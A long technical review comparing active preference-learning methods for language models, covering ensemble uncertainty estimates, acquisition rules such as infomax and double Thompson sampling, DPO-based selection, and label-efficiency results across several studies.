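Dwaracherla and colleagues represented uncertainty with an epistemic neural network (ENN). An ENN takes the prompt, the response and a third input called the epistemic index, which selects one of many plausible reward functions. With the index fixed, the network works like an ordinary reward model. Drawing the index at random several times gives different scores, and their spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

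An ensemble is the simplest ENN, and its index identifies which member to use. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten small networks, each with two layers of 128 units, on top of a frozen Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Adding more members improved performance little, whereas Gleave and Irving thought thousands might be necessary.

Since all ten networks learn from the same labels, they could end up nearly identical. To prevent this, the training loss penalizes each network for moving away from its random starting weights. Where labels are scarce, each network's predictions therefore still depend partly on those weights. The penalty weakens as labels accumulate, so after 3,200 labels it is a hundredth as strong as it was after the first 32.

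### Four ways to choose two responses

In each round, an agent (a reward model together with an acquisition function) received 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and made one query for each. The four agents chose their pairs as follows:

- The passive agent samples two different responses from Gemini Nano.
- The Boltzmann agent scores 100 candidates with a single reward model and draws two, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature). If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the first draw picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 it almost always picks the best, and at 1,000 it picks each about a third of the time.
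- The infomax agent applies the ensemble-variance rule to every pair of candidates, estimating the variance from 30 random draws of the epistemic index.
- The double Thompson sampling agent draws one index and takes the candidate with the highest score under it. It then redraws the index until a different candidate comes top. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random.

If seven of the ten members score one response highest and the other three prefer another, double Thompson sampling will almost certainly compare those two. If all ten have the same favourite, it compares that response with a random one.

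The simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It agreed with people on 75.5% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. For each query, it converted the difference between its two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled its answer from that probability. Two answers to the same query agreed 62% of the time on average, so the labels were about as noisy as human labels of text.

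### A tenfold saving with a fixed language model

To measure performance, Dwaracherla and colleagues had each agent's reward model pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated labeller then gave the probability that it would prefer this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Active exploration led to higher win rates than passive exploration, and double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 queries to match the win rate that the passive agent reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

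A tenfold saving is much larger than the noise calculation for uncertainty sampling would suggest. With 62% agreement, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.19, which implies a data efficiency of only 1.3. That calculation applies to predictions on typical comparisons, while the win rate depends on finding the best of 100 responses. A random pair has only about a 2% chance of including a response from the top 1%, so the passive agent uses nearly all its labels on responses that the final policy would never select.

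The experiment may also exaggerate the label savings because its learning curves flatten out. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the flattening to the limited capacity of the reward models, but dropping old labels could have contributed. The program trained on only the latest 3,200 labels, so the passive agent never learned from all 30,000 at once. A passive agent that kept all its labels might have needed fewer of them.

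### Separating uncertainty from better answers

The margin over the Boltzmann agent is the best measure of what uncertainty added. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the comparison fair by trying eight temperatures for that agent, and low ones worked best. A variant that always included the top-scoring response did no better. Double Thompson sampling still outperformed the best Boltzmann agent by a wide margin.

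But the two agents also used different reward models. An average over ten networks can predict better than one network even if its uncertainty estimates are poor. This probably explains little of the gap, because the ENN and the single network had similar log-likelihoods on individual comparisons after 40,000 queries. Enlarging the single network to as many as 2,048 units per layer didn't help much. A Boltzmann agent that used the ENN's average score would have been a cleaner control.

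Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ENN, so the gap between them mainly reflects the acquisition function. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept seeking information that didn't help find good responses. If they had tested only infomax, they would have found a much smaller long-run benefit from the same uncertainty estimates.

### Predicting several answers at once

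Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates without using them to choose queries. They used joint log-likelihood, which is based on the probability a model gives to several answers together. Ordinary log-likelihood scores one answer at a time, so it can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose a single reward model gives response C a probability of 0.5 against D. An ensemble has two members, which give C probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For one answer, both models predict 0.5. For three answers, the predictions differ:

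| Answers to the same query | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| C, C, D | 0.125 | 0.045 |

If labellers nearly always prefer the same response, the ensemble predicts the three answers much better. If labellers are evenly split, mixed answers are common and the ensemble usually does worse. A good joint score for the ensemble therefore requires its members to disagree on the right pairs.

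Randomly chosen queries are usually unrelated, so the test repeatedly drew from only two queries at a time. The ENN did much better than the single reward model on this joint measure. This suggests that it separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty to some extent, which Irving said the 2022 ensemble had failed to do. But the single model has no epistemic uncertainty, so it is easy to beat, and Dwaracherla and colleagues call the result a "sanity check". The joint measure also doesn't test how well the ENN's uncertainty ranks pairs by error, which Gleave and Irving's rank correlation did.

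For one prompt, the simulated labeller preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The double Thompson sampling agent and the Boltzmann agent both predicted the opposite preference at times. The ENN's confidence interval still included the correct preference, and the double Thompson sampling agent eventually corrected its prediction, but the Boltzmann agent didn't. The example shows how uncertainty estimates can help an agent recover from a mistake, though one near-tie is weak evidence that this happens often.

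### Training the language model at the same time

Gemini Nano stayed fixed during the 2024 experiment, so even a perfect reward model could only choose among responses that Gemini Nano already tended to write. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) removed this limit by updating both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. Their team at Google DeepMind included several members of the 2024 group. The language model was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, and the simulated labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

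For each prompt, the current language model generates 16 responses, and the program sends the labeller the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble. This rule is essentially infomax, though Asghari and colleagues call it information-directed exploration. After each batch, the reward model learns from the new labels. The language model then learns from the reward model's predictions, including those on a further 64 unlabelled prompts.

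The ENN has 100 ensemble members on top of the Gemma network. Each member adds the output of a trainable network to that of a small, fixed random network, called a prior network. The trainable network learns to compensate for the random one where there are labels, but elsewhere the random differences remain, so the members disagree. On a synthetic regression task, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that how well calibrated an ENN's uncertainty was depended on the kind of random prior function.

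Asghari and colleagues also added an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to the signal for each response in a pair. Without the nudge, the signal is the predicted probability that the response wins, minus 0.5. The program raises the response's probability if the signal is positive and lowers it if the signal is negative. If the better response has a predicted probability of 0.7, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to +0.25 and −0.15.

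Without the nudge, performance collapsed after some number of batches. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a poor response doesn't control which other responses become more likely, and those may be worse. The nudge makes training rely more on encouraging responses and less on suppressing them.

### Apportioning the gain from 200,000 labels to 20,000

The complete method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. In offline training, the original language model writes all the responses before its own training begins. The tenfold gain therefore combines several improvements, which Asghari and colleagues partly separated:

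| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect new responses every 25,600 labels instead of only at the start | Much better than offline training |
| Update both models every 64 labels, with the nudge | Much better than offline training |
| Remove the nudge from online training | Performance collapses; stopping early or learning more slowly avoids this but gives worse results |
| Remove the reward model from online training | Somewhat better than offline training but far behind the full online method |
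| Replace random pairs with high-variance pairs in online training | A further large improvement |

Comparing random pairs with high-variance pairs most directly measures how much uncertainty contributes. Both versions choose two of 16 responses, update after every 64 labels and use the nudge. The uncertainty-driven version has a more complex final layer, but Asghari and colleagues report that a similar layer didn't improve the other methods.

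This improvement appears only as a gap between learning curves, without a separate figure for the labels it saved. The gains multiply to give the tenfold total, so their shares depend on how many labels online training with random pairs would need to match offline training. If it needed 60,000, online updating with the nudge would account for a factor of 3.3 and uncertainty for a factor of 3. If it needed 30,000, the factors would be 6.7 and 1.5. Uncertainty can't account for all of the gain, because online training with random pairs was already much better than offline training.

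The nudge doesn't have a factor of its own. It lets online training continue at a high learning rate, so its benefit depends on how long training lasts. The ablation removed it only from the version with random pairs.

Some of the remaining improvement may come from comparing more varied responses. Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a comment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Comparing two versions of the same answer wastes a label, and a rule that chose dissimilar responses would also avoid it. The example comes from the ENN before it had seen any labels, so the disagreement can only reflect how differently the random networks respond to the two texts. The experiments didn't include a rule based on dissimilarity alone, or a Boltzmann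 agent.

Infomax did less well than double Thompson sampling in 2024 but worked well in the newer experiment, possibly because the language model changed. In 2024, the candidates always included many poor responses, and infomax could waste labels on them. The newer candidates come from a policy that has already learned to avoid poor responses, so more of the remaining uncertainty concerns answers the policy might give.

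### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need one million labels to match offline training with one billion. They extrapolated this figure from curves of the form 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) fitted to each method's win rates, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants.

Going from 20,000 labels to one million is a 50-fold increase. According to the projection, offline training would need a 5,000-fold increase, from 200,000 labels to one billion, to improve by the same amount. If it needed only a 1,000-fold increase, the final gain would be 200-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so small errors in the fitted curves make a large difference. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, although the 2024 curves had flattened by 40,000 queries.

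The measured tenfold gain would also be hard for an outside group to check, because the prompts came from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues say they didn't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### Evidence from other groups

Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore tested a similar approach in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024). They used their method, SEA, to train Pythia language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A publicly available reward model answered the queries, always choosing the response it scored higher.

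SEA uses Thompson sampling to choose the first response in each pair. When a chatbot is learning from its users, SEA chooses the second the same way, so that both responses are likely to be good. When paid labellers make the comparisons, it picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, since showing them a poor response does no harm. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as an online method that sampled both responses at random.

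Part of this saving comes from labels that the ensemble generated itself, because SEA trains the language model on preferences predicted by randomly drawn ensemble members as well as on the labels it requests. Liu and colleagues tested the components separately on the smallest model. The fairest test of uncertainty compares two versions that both learned an ensemble, used it to select the best response at test time, and did not use the generated labels. The version with active queries did better than the one with random queries. Adding the generated labels improved the results again. Another version, which followed the 2024 DeepMind design and kept the language model fixed, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

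Liu and colleagues also compared three acquisition functions by the quality of the trained policy. The rule for paid labellers did best, followed by pure uncertainty. Thompson sampling for both responses came last, although a similar rule had beaten infomax in the DeepMind experiment. Liu and colleagues point out that two responses of similar quality give the language model a weak training signal, which isn't a problem when only the reward model learns.

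The closest independent test of the DeepMind acquisition functions comes from ETH Zurich. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used 30 language models to write responses, an ensemble on a frozen network to estimate uncertainty and another large language model to judge the pairs. They then trained an ordinary reward model on each rule's labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Their accuracy measure was 0.290 before training and improved as follows:

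| How the program chose the pair | Improvement |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 responses, according to the judge | 0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 as significant. The difference between Infomax and random choice fell just short of this threshold, and double Thompson sampling did significantly worse than random choice. When Melikidze and colleagues used the labels to train a language model directly, both rules did worse than random choice.

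These results don't directly contradict the tenfold saving, because double Thompson sampling collects few labels on the mediocre and poor responses that a public benchmark also covers. The version of infomax was also cruder, since it estimated the uncertainty of each score separately and added the two. A constant offset between ensemble members could therefore count as uncertainty about the pair.

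Both of the more successful active rules favor pairs with large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one random draw with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Pairing the judge's best and worst responses doesn't use uncertainty, yet it worked about as well as double reversed Thompson sampling, although the judge had to score all 30 responses. Much of the improvement may therefore come from clear differences in quality. Pairing the best and worst responses by the ensemble's average scores would show how much uncertainty adds.

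### How simulated labellers differ from people

A simulated labeller can be noisy without being inconsistent in the ways people are. In both DeepMind experiments, the labeller had one score for each response and drew its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, the same formula the learner assumed. Its errors were independent of each other and didn't change over time. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the randomness mainly as disagreement between people, and think one person is unlikely to often give different answers to the same query.

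People can disagree in ways that this labeller can't reproduce. Suppose one third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds of all labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can produce these majorities, so a reward model will make errors here however many labels it gets. Differences between people may also explain why active queries didn't help any of Zhou and Biyik's methods when crowdworkers gave the answers.

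Unlike simulated labellers, human labellers get tired and take longer to judge some pairs than others. A high-variance pair may contain two long answers with different reasoning, while a random pair may contain two versions of the same sentence. If the selected pairs took twice as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in time, and a 33% saving in labels would become a 34% increase in time. Tired labellers might also make more mistakes on difficult pairs.

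The simulated labeller is itself a reward model, so its preferences may be easier to learn than people's, as with Gleave and Irving's oracle. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. both chose a labeller much larger than the learner so that its preferences would be too complex for the learner to copy easily, but a larger labeller can still resemble the learner in other ways.

The same model also judged the final responses in both DeepMind experiments. If it wrongly preferred long answers, an efficient learner would pick up that preference sooner and win more often, though people might like its responses less. The reported savings therefore show how quickly the learner can produce responses that the simulated labeller prefers. Measuring how quickly it can satisfy people would require people to judge the final responses, and preferably to answer the queries too.

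Even replacing one simulated labeller with another can change how methods rank. When Liu and colleagues switched from the reward model to GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, the learning curves became noisier. APL, which selects pairs by the gap between the scores implied by the model being trained, had clearly beaten passive online training at the smallest model size. With the new labeller, it started fast but finished behind passive training. XPO, which had given only a small improvement at that size, finished ahead of passive training. SEA did best with both labellers.

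## Experiments that choose preference data for training the language model

Many developers now train the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Choosing good queries is still worthwhile because each label costs as much as before, but researchers now judge a selection rule by the responses the language model writes after training.

### A reward model inside the language model

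These experiments usually train the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like RLHF, DPO aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting language model. For any reward function, the unique optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

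DPO applies this relationship in reverse. Given a partly trained language model, it works out the reward function for which that model would be the best policy:

implicit reward = β × ln(current probability of the response / its probability at the start)

The full formula has one more term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. DPO puts the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the same penalty used to train an ordinary reward model.

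Suppose β is 0.2 and training has made response A eight times as likely as it was and response B an eighth as likely. Their implicit rewards are +0.42 and −0.42, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.70. The update is weighted in proportion to how surprising the label is, with a weight of 0.3 if the labeller prefers A and 0.7 if the labeller prefers B.

Most studies report the trained model's win rate, because how often the implicit reward agrees with labellers on unseen pairs can be misleading. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of its earlier value, the gap between their implicit rewards shifts in favour of the preferred response, even though the model now writes that response half as often.

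The win rate tests uncertainty less directly than reward-model error does. A selection rule can raise the win rate by finding pairs that make good training examples, even without a useful estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty. Like any single reward model, DPO also needs an extra step, such as the dropout in *RewardUQ*, to estimate that uncertainty.

### Asking where the model is confident

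*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed two selection scores that work with ordinary DPO. Its method, APL, gave mixed results when Liu and colleagues compared it with SEA.

One score is the entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt, estimated by averaging the negative log probabilities of eight sampled responses. The score is high when the model could answer in many different ways. It also tends to be higher for long responses, because the negative log probabilities of the tokens add up. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens would score 69 and one of 20 tokens would score 14. The score measures uncertainty about what the model would write, which can be high even when it is clear which response people would prefer.

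The other score, preference certainty, is the size of the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses. In APL, Muldrew and colleagues select the pairs with the largest gaps, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* follows this rule. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the opposite rule to Muldrew and colleagues: least confidence, which selects the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Choosing pairs with large gaps is meant to find confident mistakes, which produce the largest updates, but the update weights alone don't justify the rule. Suppose the model gives one response a 0.9 probability of being preferred. The weight is 0.9 if the labeller disagrees and 0.1 if the labeller agrees, compared with 0.5 when the model rates both responses equally. The average weight is above 0.5 only if the labeller disagrees more than half the time, which would make the model worse than guessing. But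 the size of an update also depends on how much the two responses differ, and responses with a large gap probably differ more than most.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the scores on film reviews and on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with about 800 million parameters. In each round of the summary task, the model wrote two responses to each of 2,048 random prompts, and the program kept the 128 pairs with the largest gaps. The combined rule started from four times as many prompts and first kept the quarter with the highest entropy. After each round, the program reset the language model and trained it again on all the labels collected so far.

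GPT-4 answered the queries and judged the final responses. It gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice, compared with about 60% for the cheaper GPT-3.5. The average win rates over nine runs were as follows:

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
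| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The film reviews were compared with the starting model's, and the summaries with human-written ones. The standard errors were 1.2 points or less, so the largest-gap rule's lead is probably real in most of these comparisons. On film reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random choice did with 768, so it needed at least a third fewer labels to match random choice's result. Choosing by entropy alone helped little.

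None of the rules had an advantage after the first 128 labels. Implicit rewards depend on how much training has changed each response's likelihood, so before training they are all zero and there are no gaps to rank. On film reviews, the largest-gap rule's lead over random choice shrank from six points at 256 labels to three at 512 and two at 768.

Muldrew and colleagues examined the selected pairs and found that the largest-gap rule had uncovered many confident mistakes. But any rule that selects confident predictions will find more confident mistakes than random choice does, and more confident correct predictions too. They didn't train a model on the pairs with the smallest gaps, which would have shown whether confidence caused the improvement. Their results are good evidence that selection can help DPO, but provide little evidence about whether uncertainty is a good way to choose which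 pairs to label.

### A wider test of the same rule

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the combined rule on four newer language models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and following general instructions, with 10,000 training examples each. The judges that supplied the labels were DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong one; Beaver-7B, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The paper compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model.

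The paper reports results for 27 combinations of task, judge and language model, each averaged over three runs. Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of them. The active rule had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations for harmlessness, one of the six for helpfulness and three of the nine for general instructions.

With GPT-5 as the judge, choosing pairs at random beat active selection in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B trained on actively selected pairs won only 49% to 52% of comparisons with its starting model, so the training barely improved it. When trained on random pairs, it won 53% to 58%.

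The active rule seemed to help in one respect, which was preserving the model's general abilities. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also measured each model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check for such damage. When trained for harmlessness on random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. Its scores hardly changed with the active rule.

Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages. The standard deviation for Beaver was 15.9 points, about what three runs would produce if one lost 28 points and the others lost none. Actively trained models sometimes collapsed too. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B both lost more than nine points on average under either rule. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points in six cases with random choice and three with the active rule,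 which is weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable.

One collapse also shows that a high win rate can be misleading. During training with Beaver, Gemma-2B's responses became shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate at that point was above 70%.

Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random choice, or about 20.2 times as long. The extra computing time might matter little if people supplied the labels, but it is harder to justify when a model supplies them. Active selection also produced no consistent improvement here.

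### How far the negative result reaches

*Random Is Hard to Beat* concludes that active preference learning offers little to no benefit for online DPO with modern language models. But the experiment tested only one selection rule, which first selects prompts on which the model's wording is unpredictable, then selects the pairs on which the implicit reward is most confident. Neither step targets uncertain preferences or estimates what the model would learn from an answer, so the result can't show that a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would fail.

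The paper suggests that pretrained models need so little steering that almost any pair of their own responses is informative enough. If this were true in general, better selection rules wouldn't help much either. But Asghari and colleagues also started from a pretrained model and compared its own responses, and choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement clearly beat choosing them at random. The two results are compatible, since Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model and a different training method, but strong pretraining can't be enough by itself to make selection useless.

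The result is stronger evidence against the combined rule itself. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels and found an advantage for the rule, though it was already shrinking on film reviews. *Random Is Hard to Beat* trained for longer and compared the models only at the end, when a rule that only speeds up early learning would have lost its lead. That could explain a tie, but not why the active rule did worse with every GPT-5 judge.

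### Looking for large differences in quality

The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment by Melikidze and colleagues lets readers compare how the same labels affect a reward model and a language model. It used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with 30 candidate responses per prompt.

The labeller was a large language model that rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average rating became the preferred one.

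An invented example, with an ensemble's estimates for three responses, shows what the rules look for:

| Response | Estimated score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | ±0.2 |
| Y | 1.8 | ±0.9 |
| Z | −1.0 | ±0.3 |

Three older rules, Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, all compare two good responses. Infomax would compare X with Y, because the probability that X wins could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.79. Double Thompson sampling would almost always choose the same pair, since X or Y ranks first in nearly every random draw. MaxMinLCB would also choose this pair, because it picks the response with the best worst-case result and then the rival most likely to beat it.

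The two new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB, would include Z because both select for large differences in quality. DRTS would compare Z with X or Y. DeltaUCB would choose Y and Z because their scores could differ by as much as 2.7 − (−1.3) = 4.0. Uncertainty and a large estimated gap both make DeltaUCB more likely to choose a pair, so it can choose one even when there is little doubt about which response is better.

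Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's labels to tune a language model with DPO, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model as the reward model. The table shows each tuned model's average improvement on four benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, factual accuracy and response quality) beside the reward-model results from RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Reward model | Tuned language model |
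|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Infomax | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst response, according to the judge | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.100 | 0.137 |

DeltaUCB produced the best reward model and DeltaQwen the best language model. DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both, and their language-model scores differ by no more than 0.008, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

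Infomax selects for uncertain preferences most directly, and its labels were more useful for training the reward model than the language model. This fits Liu and colleagues' point about responses of similar quality. A label on a close pair can correct a reward model's scores, but DPO uses it to raise the probability of one response and lower that of another that is nearly as good.

DeltaQwen's success shows that tuning a language model well doesn't require uncertainty estimates. Without using an ensemble or a judge, it always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Its reward model was poor, probably because it was trained on responses from only two models. It may have learned only to recognise the larger model's style.

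The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which measures response quality, accounts for over half of DRTS's lead over random choice and about two thirds of DeltaUCB's. DeltaUCB did no better than random choice on following instructions.

Active selection also reduced the number of labels needed more for language models than for reward models. Language models tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those tuned on 60,000 random pairs, with at least 83% fewer labels. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, or about a third fewer. The larger reduction mostly reflects the value of clear contrasts in DPO, so it shouldn't count as evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

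Some of the older rules' poor results may be specific to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the language-model test with IPO and SimPO, two related training methods. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best, while DeltaQwen did considerably worse than it had with DPO. Random choice and double Thompson sampling improved greatly, but only with large datasets.

### Choosing prompts instead of pairs

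A program can also save labels by choosing which prompts to ask about. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) treat this as a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks a prompt, has two responses compared and tries to find a good policy. They prove a polynomial bound on their algorithm's worst-case loss. The theorem supports choosing prompts in principle but doesn't measure how many human labels this would save.

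*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each prompt by its preference variance. The language model writes five responses to the prompt, a fixed reward model predicts the probability that each would beat each of the others, and the score is the variance of these probabilities. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because it gets much the same answer every time, while a request for help with hacking scores high because it may get either a refusal or instructions.

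Preference variance is highest where the reward model's predictions are most certain. Each pair counts once in each order, so the predicted probabilities p always average 0.5. The variance is therefore the average of (p − 0.5)², which equals 0.25 minus the average of p(1 − p). It is zero if every prediction is a tie and 0.16 if every prediction is 90/10. Choosing high-variance prompts therefore avoids the near-ties that uncertainty sampling would choose.

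Guo and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on the size of a DPO update. The bound is proportional to the cube root of the preference variance, so reducing the variance to an eighth halves the bound. A prompt with very low variance therefore can't change the model much, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a high-variance prompt will change it a lot or improve it.

In the main experiment, a reward model labeled the response it scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. Using two prompt collections, Guo and colleagues trained two language models on either the half of the prompts with the highest variance or a random half. The high-variance half gave small gains over the random half in every comparison, of 0.2 to 3.4 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard.

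Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original labels. A model trained on the top 10% of prompts won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for a model trained on all of them. But a random 10% might have done nearly as well, since the model trained on everything stopped improving after about two thirds of the data. UltraFeedback is a synthetic dataset whose labels come from a language-model judge, as Melikidze and colleagues describe, although Guo and colleagues call the labels human annotations.

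### Asking about some pairs and labelling the rest automatically

Active selection leaves most of the pool unlabelled. CoAct, the method of Xu, Parmar and colleagues, also uses pairs that the language model labels itself. It works on mathematics and physics problems, which have definite answers:

1. The model solves each problem eight times. The response with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and the response with the least common answer becomes the rejected one.
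2. If fewer than about half the attempts agree on the most common answer, the pair counts as uncertain. The program sends the 150 least consistent pairs to the labeller.
3. It sends 150 more from the consistent group, choosing the problems least like those the model is known to have ranked correctly.
4. It trains the model with DPO on these 300 labels and on the remaining consistent pairs, which keep the model's own labels. It also adds new problems that the model has written and labelled.

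The distance measure in step 3 is a form of uncertainty. On school mathematics, 83% of the pairs it selected were wrong, compared with 70% when the program selected the least consistent pairs from the same group. Random selection found far fewer errors. Eight attempts can agree on a wrong answer, just as the members of an ensemble can share a mistake, and distance from familiar problems helped to reveal such cases.

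GPT-5, which had the correct answers, did the labelling. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after four rounds. The table includes the smallest-gap rule that Xu and colleagues attribute to Muldrew's group.

| Language model | Task | Random | Smallest gap | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | School mathematics | 34.6 | 37.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Competition mathematics | 12.1 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
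| Llama 3 8B | Physics | 9.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Competition mathematics | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Physics | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.0 |

CoAct did best throughout, but mostly because it added self-labelled pairs and new problems. Without this extra data, Llama 3 solved 36.4%, 12.0% and 13.5% of the problems in the three tasks. Choosing which pairs to label therefore accounts for only about two points of CoAct's nine-point lead over random choice on school mathematics, and for none of its gain on competition mathematics.

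Xu and colleagues explain the value of the extra data with a formula in which each self-labelled pair is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a correct label if a share ε of the pairs is wrong. In the first round on school mathematics, Llama 3 trained on about 565 such pairs, and GPT-5 agreed with roughly 80% of the labels produced this way. With ε at 0.2, the pairs would be worth about 203 correct labels, on top of the 300 from GPT-5. The real value may be lower, because the formula assumes random errors and a model's own errors are likely to follow a pattern.

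The smallest-gap rule beat random choice on four of the six tests. The largest improvements were in physics, where the test has only 156 problems, so seven points amount to 11 problems. Still, the rule may suit these tasks better than it suits ordinary text. If one solution is right and the other is wrong, a labeller with the correct answers can settle a pair that the model scores similarly, but people may disagree about which of two similarly scored summaries is better.

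Skywork-Reward-V2, which served as a judge in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, came from a larger project that also combined people and models. Its developers built the preference data for their reward models this way in 2025. According to Xu and colleagues, the method pools the judgements of a group of strong language models, which takes a lot of resources. The quality of the resulting reward models doesn't show how much the selection contributed, because the amount of data and the checking of labels could also explain it.

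### The rules side by side

Only infomax and the smallest-gap rule mainly select pairs on which the preference itself is uncertain. Models supplied the labels in every comparison below, so none of the comparisons tests these rules with human labels.

| Study | What the rule seeks | Labeller | Measure | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Largest implicit reward gap | GPT-4 | Win rate | +2 points on film reviews and +4 on summaries at the largest budgets |
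| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | High entropy, then largest gap | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate | Lower in 17 of 27 combinations |
| Melikidze and colleagues, infomax | Most uncertain preference | Large language model | Benchmark scores | Reward model +0.019 (within noise), language model −0.030 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | Large language model | Benchmark scores | Reward model −0.054, language model −0.023 |
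| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS | Likely best and likely worst response | Large language model | Benchmark scores | Reward model +0.034, language model +0.081 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | Large language model | Benchmark scores | Reward model +0.061, language model +0.074 |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with clear preferences | Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | +0.2 to +3.4 points |
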